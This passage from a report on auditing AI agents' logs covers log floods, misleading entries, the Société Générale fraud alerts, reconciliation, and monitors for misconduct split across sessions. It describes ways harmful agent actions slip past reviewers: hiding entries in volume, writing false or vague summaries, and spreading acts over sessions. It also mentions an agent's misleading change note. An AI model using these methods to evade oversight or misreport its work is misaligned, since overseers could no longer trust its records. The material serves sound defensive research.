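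The reviewer also has to know what to look for. Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which looks for patterns described in advance, from anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual. Signature detection is usually more precise, but it has difficulty detecting attacks nobody has seen before. Cloudflare found Fina's certificates quickly, but only once it knew which address to search for.

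A search also requires the text to be in the log. Sharif's draft replaces tool arguments with digests, so a search would not find an account number inside an argument.

### Floods that reviewers can see and shrink

A sudden jump in the number of entries is easy to notice. If an agent normally writes 300 entries per session and one session has 30,000, a simple count will reveal it before anyone reads the log. The cause may be innocent, but someone will now read a session that might otherwise have gone unread.

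Reviewers can also group repetitive entries. Suppose nine million of the ten million entries record listings of the same folder and differ only in their timestamps. A program can replace each timestamp with a placeholder and collapse the now-identical entries into one line with a count, which the reviewer reads once. One million other entries remain, and the chance of finding a bad one by random reading goes back up from 0.4% to 3.9%.

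Filtering is similar, except that someone writes a rule in advance to remove entries that need no attention, as Cloudflare did when it removed its own routine renewals from customers' alerts. The filter should work on a copy, because deleting entries from the log itself would break the hash chain. A filter can remove a harmful entry that has the same form as the routine ones. Reading a random sample of the discarded entries gives some protection against that.

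All of these methods depend on the flood of entries being unusual or repetitive. The records of a million customer-service conversations are neither, because every conversation is different and no session is longer than it should be. Volume from ordinary work can therefore be harder to reduce than volume that somebody produced to hide something.

### Document dumps in US lawsuits

American courts have dealt for decades with parties who use volume to hide evidence. During discovery in a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company with one damaging memo might hand it over among a hundred thousand harmless pages, which lawyers call a document dump.

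Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party either to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or to organise and label them to match the categories in the request. The requirement dates from 1980, after a committee of the American Bar Association reported that parties were deliberately mixing critical documents with others to obscure their significance. By default, a party must produce electronic files in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form.

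The rule governs how a party arranges its documents, so a judge can enforce it without deciding whether the party meant to hide anything. This is useful because, as noted earlier, the same pile of paper can result from malice or bad habits.

The first option works only as well as the party's own filing system. In *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck* (1976), a plaintiff who had been burned when a pair of pyjamas caught fire asked for records of similar complaints. Sears answered that it had no practical way to find them because it filed complaints by the claimant's name, not by product. The court rejected this excuse. An agent's log has a similar drawback because it is usually in chronological order. A regulator who wants every payment an agent made would do better with the second option or a searchable copy. Searchable text lets the recipient look for account numbers and names directly, which makes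 a dump much less effective at hiding entries.

### When banks report too much

Banks can swamp investigators without wanting to hide anything. In the United States, a bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models how honest banks can end up reporting so much that the reports become useless. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction:

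1. The transaction has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it gets a high or low signal, which is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to report, at some cost. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate. More effort costs more and gives a better chance of uncovering the truth.
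5. If the government proves laundering and the bank didn't report it, the government fines the bank. A needless report brings no fine.

In an example with invented numbers, one transaction in a hundred is laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. The government therefore puts most of its effort into reported transactions, uncovering 74% of any laundering among them but only 1% among the rest. A report costs the bank $50 and monitoring costs $10.

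If a bank gets a low signal and doesn't report the transaction, it pays the fine F only if the transaction is laundering and the government finds out, so the expected cost is 0.0011 × 0.01 × F. When F is above roughly $4.5 million, this exceeds the $50 cost of a report, and the bank does better to report everything, including transactions it thinks are almost certainly legal. When F is below about $170,000, the bank does better not to monitor at all. Between those figures, it monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants.

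The government uncovers about 67% of laundering when the bank reports selectively. If the bank reports everything, a report no longer raises the chance of laundering above 1%, so the government has to spread its effort evenly. It then uncovers about 9%, the same as if the bank had reported nothing, and the monitoring and paperwork are wasted.

Takáts recommends lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of reporting and so double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder, which makes any given fine more threatening.

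The evidence in the paper covers 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks climbed steeply. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This fits the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, and the argument relies on rough estimates that laundering stayed constant.

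Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Both findings can be true, because in Takáts's model pressure improves reporting until it passes the upper threshold, and the pressure on the Italian banks may have been below it.

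The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the United States has kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives totals of 4.3 million for fiscal 2022, 4.6 million for 2023, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025, which is about 13,000 a day.

It is hard to establish whether this is too many. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no comprehensive data on the results of illicit finance investigations. In the partial data it had, guilty outcomes for defendants charged under money-laundering statutes fell from 1,204 in fiscal 2018 to 971 in fiscal 2022. FinCEN's surveys of its users are favourable, but only 2 to 10% of those asked between 2018 and 2022 responded.

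In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted over 63.9 million searches of its data, which includes suspicious activity reports and several other kinds of report. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had at least one filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% had started from a filing. Most of the time, then, investigators already had a suspect and looked up the name. Volume barely affects this kind of exact search. It does more harm when the report itself is supposed to draw attention to a crime.

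Takáts's dilution happens because a report is meant to single out a transaction. A log entry isn't meant to single anything out, so a company can log everything its agents do without making any entry less informative. The company's alarms correspond to the bank's reports. If it punishes its monitoring team for missed incidents but never for false alarms, the team has the same incentive as the bank to flag everything.

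Some bank reports work more like log entries. Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, suspicious or not. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold, and FinCEN agreed. With a higher threshold, however, an investigator who later searched for a suspect's name would no longer find the smaller cash deposits.

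## Entries that look innocuous

An innocuous-looking entry records part of a harmful act but reads like routine work. A search, an alarm or luck can lead a reviewer to the right entry, and the reviewer may still see nothing wrong with it. Reading more of the log does little to help, because the difficulty is in recognizing what the entry records.

### Three ways an entry can mislead

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's file server deletes a week of backups that the company needed. Any of these entries could record it:

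| Entry | What the agent did | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Moved old backups to the archive" | Deleted the backups | Fidelity |
| "Ran maintenance script" | Ran a script that deleted the backups | Reviewability |
| "Deleted 41 backup files dated 3 to 9 March" | Deleted exactly those files, which a court had ordered the company to keep | Neither, read alone |

A reviewer who believes the false archive entry will look for the files in the wrong place, if they look at all. The maintenance entry is true, so it has fidelity, but it doesn't show what the script did. A reader can find that out from a copy of the script as it stood that day, if someone kept one.

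The entry about the 41 files is accurate and specific. It looks harmless only because it doesn't mention the court order. If the order appears in the agent's instructions several hundred entries earlier, and nothing links it to this entry, the log as a whole lacks reviewability. If the order exists only in the legal department's files, the log may have no fault, and a reviewer could read all of it without learning that the deletion was forbidden. The missing context can also be another of the agent's acts, since some acts are harmful only in combination.

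The logs are intact in all three cases because nobody altered the entries after the harness wrote them, and a false entry gets a valid digest just as a true one does. Integrity still has some value, because the agent or its operator can't later replace "moved" with "deleted" and claim the log was always correct.

### The agent's account and the server's record

Agents write summaries of their sessions, and coding agents also write change notes, which briefly describe edits to a program. Both are what this report earlier called narration, and they are weaker evidence than records made by the system the agent acted on, such as a file server's list of deleted files.

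How far a statement should move a reader depends on how likely the reader would be to see it if it were false:

odds after reading = odds before × P(statement | true) / P(statement | false)

A reader learns little from a log entry if its author would write much the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent's repairs to a program pass their tests 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent writes "tests pass" in 99% of the sessions where they do and in 50% of the sessions where they don't. Reading that line multiplies the odds by about 2 and raises the chance that the tests passed from 80% to 89%. If the test program reports a pass for 99% of good repairs and 1% of bad ones, reading a pass in its output multiplies the original odds by 99 and raises the chance from 80% to 99.7%.

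An agent's account can be unreliable even when the agent is honest. If it misreads a folder name and deletes the wrong files, its summary will probably contain the same mistake, but the server lists the files the agent actually deleted. Agreement between the change note, the visible reasoning and the closing summary adds little, because all three come from the agent.

The server's record shows that 41 files are gone but not whether anyone had permission to delete them. An agent may also have run a test that doesn't cover the fault, in which case the output is accurate but irrelevant. The agent's description is therefore worth keeping as a claim to check, and a mismatch between it and the edit is a warning. The danger is that a reviewer reads the description and only skims the edit. Even when the mismatch is visible, a reviewer can underestimate its importance, as an AI reviewer did with a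 misleading change note in the OpenAI agents' records of July 2026.

### What a check on form can catch

A company can try to prevent vague entries with a form that requires a reason, an approver and a scope, and software that rejects any entry missing one of them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines how much such software can detect.

The paper is about decision records, which document how someone settled an open question, such as whether an image may appear in an advertising campaign. Logs of agents' work contain such decisions whenever someone marks a change "approved" or an alert "closed". Brandes distinguishes four properties of a decision record. *Conformance* means that the record has the required form, with its fields present, filled in and consistent with one another. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see how far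 to rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. *Fidelity* has the same meaning as in this report. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. Software can check conformance, but judging adequacy requires a reader, and judging fidelity requires evidence from outside the record. Reviewability is close to adequacy but also requires that a reader can find the record.

Brandes wrote three sample records and produced 164 defective copies, each with a single defect. Schema validation, which compares a record with a written specification of its fields, gave these results:

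| Defect | Copies | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer left blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record made inconsistent | 30 | 0 |

Validation even accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to hold the substance of the decision were blank. Brandes designed three further checks for the other 113 defects, so they inevitably caught them all. Brandes also chose how many copies of each kind to make, so the overall figure of 51 out of 164 can't be used to estimate how validation would perform on real records.

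One of two other constructed records is a more elaborate version of the archive entry. People labelling an item for a dataset had disagreed, and a model's suggested label had differed too. Brandes rewrote the record to show everyone agreeing. The rewritten record passed all four checks and read well. Nothing inside it could have exposed the change, but comparing it with the labelling platform's own log would have.

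The other record was truthful, but the decision in it was wrong. Under the rule, a change to a clinical trial's registered outcome was "material" if it came after the trial had started enrolling patients. The record classed a change as "material" even though its own evidence showed that the change came before enrolment. It passed every automatic check, but anyone who applied the rule to the listed dates would find the mistake. An accurate, detailed record can therefore expose a bad decision if someone checks the decision against the evidence, rather than only checking that every field is filled in.

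Brandes also examined real records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and a public database collects these statements. Brandes took 25 of them, each from a different platform. The database has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements gave no such explanation in any free text. On a stricter reading, which required a fact about the particular item, 24 gave none. In the one statement that satisfied both readings, the platform said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. In another, the required field for the facts contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty", which a check for blank fields accepts. Brandes had expected most statements to explain the rule's application in full.

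The sample of statements is small, and 23 of them came from one day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The sample records were synthetic, and the same person wrote the specification, the checks and the defects. No one tested whether readers do better with fuller records. The study still proves that a false record can pass all four checks and that a nearly empty one can pass schema validation, because one example of each is enough. How often this happens in agents' logs is unknown.

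Forms can also produce stock answers. The example records that came with Brandes's own specification repeated the same instructions for challenging a decision, word for word, in five unrelated fields, from dataset labels to software. A reader of one record might not notice, but a program that compares records can flag the repetition.

### When people shape their own records

People write some of the records around an AI agent, including approvals, incident notes and explanations of alerts, and they may have reasons to make these look good. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, in many cases by becoming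 more careful. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

Chappidi and colleagues say that people in this position may, for example, adjust the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsify entries. They don't report how many respondents had seen any of this. Brandes cites the survey as evidence that some respondents described colleagues doing these things, which goes further than the published results. The clearest account comes from one respondent, who had known people to change information en masse so that it met their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

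A tamper-evident log would expose those mass changes because they alter existing entries, but it would miss an employee who chose the flattering category when first making the entry. The temptation to do this is probably common, since 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. The 23 reports of resistance can't be used to estimate how often records are falsified. All are second-hand impressions from an online panel, and some are about people who avoided record-keeping because they found the software difficult.

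### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Suspicious entries can also get past reviewers who notice them. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had used false entries in its systems to conceal enormous unauthorised positions, which lost the bank €4.9 billion.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, identifies 74 alerts about the trader's transactions between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors counted an alert whenever control staff exchanged emails about an anomaly in them. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could establish no link for the other ten. Four controls produced most of them:

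| Control | Alerts | How staff dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, notified the trader and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Trading desk's figures against the accounts | 13 | Followed procedure but did not verify the trader's explanations, even improbable ones |
| Trading desk's transactions against the processing systems | 10 | Followed procedure without verifying explanations or telling their managers |
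| Accounts between companies in the group | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their managers even when the sums were large |

The inspectors found few cases in which staff had broken procedure. The procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies but mostly didn't require them to check whether the explanations were true. Staff closed an alert once the discrepancy was gone, and the trader himself was best placed to remove it. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which reviewed the inspectors' findings for the bank's board, concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with verifying its explanation.

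The last alerts began on 7 January 2008, when a daily risk report showed a very high exposure to one counterparty, the firm on the other side of eight of the trader's transactions. The amount was so large that staff suspected an error. The next day an employee asked the trader about it, and he gave a short, technical answer that she later admitted she hadn't understood. On 9 January he said he had cancelled the transactions. The figure disappeared from the report, and on 10 January the risk team considered the matter closed.

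The issue came back only because another team was calculating the bank's capital requirements from data it had received on 8 January, before the cancellation. On 15 January that team saw the same eight transactions and began asking about them. Over the next three days, staff from several departments emailed, telephoned and met the trader, and some of them did not understand his explanations. One set of checks found that the documents matched the transactions, but the documents were forged. On 18 January a manager proposed telephoning the bank that the trader now named as the real counterparty. The call, planned for the next day, a Saturday, revealed that the deal did not exist.

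The trader built up his final position, worth €49 billion, between 2 and 18 January. If someone had made that telephone call on 8 January, when an employee first failed to follow his answer, the position would still have been growing. In Brandes's terms, "closed" was a decision without an adequate record. The message that ended the matter on 10 January recorded only that someone had corrected the deals the evening before. A reviewer could not have worked out from it what had been wrong with the deals or why they were now right.

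This account comes from the bank, which had an interest in presenting the trader as skilful. A criminal investigation was also under way, so the inspectors could not interview everyone they wanted to. But outsiders reached similar conclusions about the controls. According to the French journal Revue Banque, France's banking regulator reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million for failures of internal control. Euronews' *French court cuts damages owed by rogue trader Jerome Kerviel* (2016) reports that an appeal court found the trader "partially responsible" for the losses and the bank's oversight deficient. The court cut the damages he owed from the full €4.9 billion to €1 million.

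Hindsight is a bigger problem with the figure of 74, because the inspectors knew whose transactions to look for. They don't report how many similar alerts the same staff handled about other traders, or how many of those were innocent, so readers can't tell from their report how suspicious one of these alerts should have looked at the time.

### Does context give such entries away?

The inspectors found many signs, but context may not always expose an innocuous-looking entry, even to a careful reader. It can do so when the effects of a harmful act leave traces. The trader, for example, declared €25 million of earnings in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account. When the inspectors rebuilt his legitimate trades of that kind one by one, they could explain only about €3 million. His managers had the declared figure but did not ask for a detailed examination of it.

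But the context has to reach someone who can interpret it. The bank's broker sent a daily statement of the deposits it required, broken down by account. From April 2007 the trader's main operating centre accounted for about a quarter of the deposits the division paid to that broker in Frankfurt, and for up to 60% in early November. The office that received the statement never analysed the breakdown and didn't know that the account belonged solely to this centre. A monthly spreadsheet showing the centre's share of the cost went to a manager five levels above the trader, who was too senior to study it in detail, but not to the two managers directly above the trader.

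Context can also make a harmful entry look more ordinary. The market risk team had seen many anomalies caused by faulty recording, so it was sensible to suspect the same cause first when another appeared. That guess may well have been right most of the time. The base-rate problem from the previous section thus also affects how reviewers interpret alarms they have already received.

The context of an innocent person's entries can also look suspicious. After the fraud, the bank searched its trading divisions worldwide for anyone using similar mechanisms, checking transactions and warning signs such as taking little holiday, fast-growing profits or letters from a stock exchange. It picked out 315 employees for examination. After interviewing people and verifying transactions, the inspectors concluded that none of the 315 had used these mechanisms. Such checks are much more work than reading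 an entry's context.

Sometimes the record contains no clue. Brandes's falsified labelling decision is consistent throughout, and the entry about the 41 backup files is true. Reading the surrounding entries helps only if they contain the relevant fact; otherwise the reviewer needs a record that someone else keeps.

### Independent confirmation and reconciliation

Independent confirmation means asking someone other than the actor whether an entry is true, as the Société Générale manager proposed to do by calling the other bank. Reconciliation means comparing two separately kept records of the same events and explaining every difference.

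The formula for odds shows why a telephone call to the other bank can be more informative than a trader's explanation. Suppose 5% of alerts of a certain kind are misconduct, and that honest traders give a plausible explanation 95% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time. A plausible explanation then lowers the chance of misconduct only from 5% to 4.2%, which is too little to justify closing the alert. Suppose also that the other bank confirms 98% of genuine deals and 1% of invented ones. Without the explanation, the call would change the chance of misconduct from 5% to about 0.05% if the bank confirms the deal, or to 72% if it doesn't.

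The confirmation has to come from someone independent. In July 2007 control staff questioned the trader's assistant, who worked for a separate department. The assistant asked the trader and passed on his explanation unchanged, so the trader was still the only source. A company has the same problem if it asks an agent whether the agent's own summary is correct, or asks another agent that has read only that summary.

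The trader also supported his explanations with seven forged emails. The inspectors found visible anomalies, such as an altered signature, in four of them. When they searched the bank's email archive for messages from the supposed senders on the relevant dates, they found none for any of the seven. This comparison slightly overstates how well the archive search detects forgeries, because the search was one of the ways the inspectors identified them. Still, a careful reading would have missed three of the seven, and the archive had been available to search throughout.

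Reconciliation covers every entry, so nobody has to find an entry suspicious first. If an agent pays invoices, a program can match each payment in its log with the bank's statement. This exposes both missing and false entries, as did the second writer that Dai and colleagues tested, though a payment that appears only in the log may simply have failed. The file server's list of deletions would contradict "moved old backups to the archive" and fill in what "ran maintenance script" left out.

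At Société Générale, inspectors compared the trading desk's futures positions for 18 January 2008 with those of the depositary, the outside institution holding the contracts, and found 24 fictitious trades. For forwards, which are private contracts with no depositary, the inspectors looked for a confirmation of each deal in the portfolios at risk and identified eleven more fictitious trades. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) made stronger confirmation a priority and also listed better reconciliation with depositaries and checks on cancelled and modified trades. The repairs occupied nearly 200 people and were to cost more than €100 million over two years.

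The inspectors' work also shows where reconciliation breaks down:

- **Messy records.** They could not reconcile the bank's share holdings at all, because the two sets of records already differed in too many places. A false entry is hard to find among hundreds of honest mistakes, so a company has to clear up routine mismatches before the unusual ones can mean anything.
- **Totals.** The bank settled with its broker in one daily sum covering many traders. Even afterwards, the inspectors found no direct correlation between the cash paid to the broker and the trader's futures positions. Two totals can agree, or differ for ordinary reasons, while an entry inside them is false.
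- **Dates.** The same comparison of futures for 31 December 2007 found nothing, because the trader had no unauthorised index positions left on that day. A comparison at one date covers only what the books hold then, whereas an agent's log and a bank statement list events and can be matched for the whole period.

Someone also has to resolve the discrepancies that reconciliation finds. Several of the 74 alerts came from reconciliations that had correctly found one. If staff can close a mismatch once the agent's operator gives a reason, the company is repeating the procedure that failed in 2007. A better rule would require evidence from the other record, or from whoever keeps it, before anyone marks a mismatch as resolved.

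Neither method is much help in catching an act that is harmful only in context. When the agent deletes 41 backup files, the log will match the file server's list perfectly. To catch that deletion, the company has to compare the log with a record of what the agent was allowed to do, such as a list of files under court order, approved suppliers or permitted recipients. Somebody has to write that record before the agent acts and keep it up to date, and it will cover only the kinds of harm they thought of.

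## Misconduct split across many sessions

The fact that makes an entry harmful may lie in another session. Here are two requests to a company's office agent, a week apart:

- A sales manager asks for a list of customers. The agent exports it to a shared project folder that only employees can open.
- An engineer asks the agent to give an outside contractor access to the project folder, so that the contractor can see the timetable. The agent does so.

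The contractor can now read the customer list. Both requests were reasonable, and the company's rules allowed both actions. The first transcript doesn't mention a contractor and the second doesn't mention customers, so a reviewer can read each one correctly and still miss the leak.

Split misconduct is a harmful act whose steps are spread across several sessions. Reviewers examine one session at a time, so no single review shows them the whole act.

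### Why better reading of single transcripts can't solve it

The export would have been harmless if the folder had stayed closed to outsiders, and opening the folder would have been harmless if it had held only a timetable. In either case, the reviewer would see the same transcript as in the leak and would have to give the same verdict. A reviewer who judges transcripts one at a time must therefore either clear both sessions and miss the leak, or flag one of them and also flag every harmless session like it. More skill or time wouldn't change this. Zhao and colleagues' proof about unlogged emails works the same way, because there too the checker can't tell a good case from a bad one.

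In real cases, one of the sessions may contain something odd. Most tests of session linking concern people who misuse AI systems, so their results are only a rough guide to agents that misbehave on their own. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of judging 336 scenarios, some harmful and some taken from ordinary conversations. A model that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful scenarios. When the same model listed what each session had produced, and a program combined the lists for each user, the share caught rose to 75.0%.

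Nearly all the flags were correct with either method, but harmful scenarios were far more common in the test than they would be in a company's log. If half the scenarios were harmful, the published scores imply that the combined method wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, if one case in a thousand were harmful, about one flag in fifty would be correct.

### Cash deposits and the law on structuring

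Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another that afternoon. Together the deposits exceed the $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report, but a clerk who checks each one separately will see nothing to report.

The regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* addresses splitting by requiring a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so $6,000 paid in and $5,000 withdrawn would not trigger a report.

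This rule applies whatever the customer's motive. A separate regulation, *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, makes it an offence to split transactions deliberately, which is called structuring. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions* define structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements".

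The offence of structuring covers far more than the daily total does, since it has no minimum amount and can span several banks and any number of days. It depends on the depositor's purpose because deposits alone may not distinguish a structurer from a shop that innocently banks $9,000 of takings every evening. A computer can add up a day's deposits, but a person has to investigate to establish their purpose.

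The daily total works because the bank has a stable identity, a time window and a quantity it can add up. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes a manual for US bank examiners, explains in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* that the bank must record the specific details it used to verify the customer's identity, such as a driver's licence number. The bank may not write "known customer" on the report instead.

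### Which of these a company has for its agents

Suppose the company also requires a manager's approval for any purchase over £10,000. Its agent pays the same supplier £4,000 in each of three sessions, for parts of one job. A rule like the bank's could catch this, but it would need some changes to catch the leak from the shared folder.

| What the rule needs | Cash deposits | The agent's payments | The shared folder |
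|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer | The department the agent paid for, if the log records it | The folder |
| Time window | One business day | A period the company must choose | As long as the list stays in the folder |
| Quantity | Dollars | Pounds | None |

Identity is the weakest of the three. A session number can't link sessions because it changes every time, and a model's name may be the same in every session, so it links them all. An opinion piece in MIT Technology Review, summarised in Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), reports that researchers examined the four most widely used agent frameworks and found no persistent agent identifiers and no records of which people had approved which tasks. The piece compares this to a bank that gives a thousand employees access to customers' accounts and changes their badges every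 day.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Delegation makes this particularly difficult because one agent can start others, and the survey *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process. Nian and colleagues report that the records they tested identified the agent that carried out an action but not the chain of agents and people who had requested it. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording that chain, cites a warning from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, that current protocols also work poorly when one agent acts for several parties at once.

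A company can detect some split payments without deciding what makes two sessions "the same agent". It could add up payments by department and supplier, much as the bank's rule covers transactions "on behalf of" a person, whoever brings the cash to the counter. The three payments would then total £12,000 whether one agent made them or three.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a suitable log record for delegated work. The record includes the identity of the calling agent, an identifier for the calling task and another for the whole workflow. If one session starts a second and the second starts a third, a program can follow the calling-task identifiers back to the original request. These fields would not link the export to the contractor's access, because the two requests came from different people and belonged to different workflows. To link them, the log also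 has to record which folder each session used.

The time window is easier, since log entries normally carry timestamps, but agents' work has no natural equivalent of the business day. A short window misses acts that take longer, while lengthening it catches more innocent totals. For example, a department that legitimately spends £2,500 a month with a supplier passes £10,000 in the fifth month.

Money and exported records can be added up, but a customer list and a contractor's access can't. Isak and Dressman's method replaces the sum with a checklist. Experts first write down the components of each harm they want to catch. For the leak, these might be "customer data in the folder" and "outsider has access to the folder". The first session has the first component but not the second, which the program writes as 10, and the second session gets 01. The program then combines them so that a component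 counts as present if any session had it:

10 OR 01 = 11

Both components are now present, so it raises a flag. Repeating a step doesn't change the result, and neither do harmless sessions, though they would lower an average. Isak and Dressman let the operator set how many components are needed for a flag.

The checklist catches only harms that somebody has described in advance. The method also depends on combining the right sessions. Isak and Dressman combined them by user, which would have separated the two halves of the leak in the example because they occurred in different users' sessions. Grouping by folder would have joined them.

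### The cost of searching combinations

If a company doesn't know which sessions belong together, it has to compare them all. The number of pairs among 10,000 sessions is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

and there are about 167 billion sets of three. At one minute per pair, a person working full time would need more than 400 years for the pairs alone.

Now suppose that the log shows which folder, account or database each session used, and that this sorts the sessions into 500 groups of 20. Each group has 190 pairs, so there are 95,000 pairs in all. The number of triples falls to 570,000. In general, N sessions in groups of g have

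N(g − 1)/2

pairs within groups. If a log grows tenfold and the groups stay the same size, there are ten times as many pairs to check. Without groups there would be about a hundred times as many.

One person checking a pair a minute would still need about 40 weeks to review 95,000 pairs, so the company would want a program to screen them first. Grouping would also reduce the program's false alarms. A program that wrongly flags one harmless pair in 100,000, the rate Axelsson called for, would raise about 500 false alarms if run on all the pairs but only about one if run on the grouped pairs.

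Sessions can also be grouped by what they are about. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, represent each session's text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Their monitor compares each new request with each group's average, then adds it to the closest group or starts a new one. This avoids regrouping everything whenever a request arrives, which would take time proportional to the square of the number of transcripts. When a group has collected enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together.

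With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, Brown and colleagues' monitor, which groups conversations, caught 65.8% of the split acts. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught at most 55%. Both wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, or 147 in every 10,000. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught between 81% and 87%, depending on its settings, and the other caught 75%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and conclude that their monitor helps with split misuse but doesn't solve it.

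### What grouping misses

The 95,000 pairs are only 0.2% of all the pairs in the log. The company assumes that the harmful combinations are among them, and it can be wrong for several ordinary reasons.

Two sessions may refer to the same folder by different names, such as a file path in one and a web link in the other. The connection between sessions may also be missing from the log, as when an employee copies a paragraph from one session's output into another's instructions. A summary of a confidential file may not mention the file. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, notes that information can also pass between sessions through a database row, a scheduled job or a setting that the next agent reads, often with nothing to show which session it came from.

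A resource that everybody uses causes the opposite problem. If all 10,000 sessions read the company calendar, grouping by calendar puts them all in one group and leaves the same 50 million pairs to compare. Grouping by subject can miss the folder example too, because exporting customer data and admitting a contractor are different kinds of work. A company probably needs several groupings, by folder, account, workflow and subject, which means more comparisons and more false alarms.

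An AI reviewer may miss harm split across sessions even when it reads the whole log. Azarafrooz gave a model every incoming message in order, well within its input limit. On cases rewritten so that no single session revealed the harm, the model's detection rate fell by roughly half. It fell by about as much when the model judged each session separately. Only a third method, in which a program picked the 50 most significant fragments for the model to read, avoided such a drop. Each set had only 54 scenarios and all the models came from one developer, so the result is suggestive at best. Isak and Dressman tested a similar method that kept 20 messages, and it caught 72.0% of harmful scenarios, only slightly fewer than their checklist.

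Better links in the log itself may matter more than the choice of method. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compared multi-agent systems' own records of incidents with versions that also linked each step to the next, showing which agent received an item, which used it and what followed. With the links, the score for identifying the responsible agent rose from 29.7% to 95.5%. The score falls both for missing the right agent and for naming a wrong one. The result applies to investigators who already know that something went wrong, and the researchers who ran the test also supplied the linked records.

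### Splitting is also how agents normally work

A company has no reason to be suspicious when an agent spreads its work over several sessions, whereas a bank may wonder why a customer makes five small deposits. Agents hand parts of a task to other agents, stop and start again the next day, and leave notes in shared files for the next session. *OpenRath* (2026), which proposes software for managing agents' sessions, observes that a transcript may still show the final answer while the record of how the agents reached it is scattered across tool logs, memory stores and the files they changed. If reviewers treated every divided task as a warning sign, they would flag a lot of ordinary work.

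Harm can spread through the normal channels that agents use to pass on work. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) traces a case in MetaGPT, a system in which agents take roles in a software team. An "architect" agent planned a program and wrote the specification to a file. The file was corrupted, and an "engineer" agent then read it and wrote code for the wrong task. The system did not check the file before the engineer used it. A reviewer with only the engineer's transcript would see an agent following its specification.

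### Does it take memory, coordination or intent?

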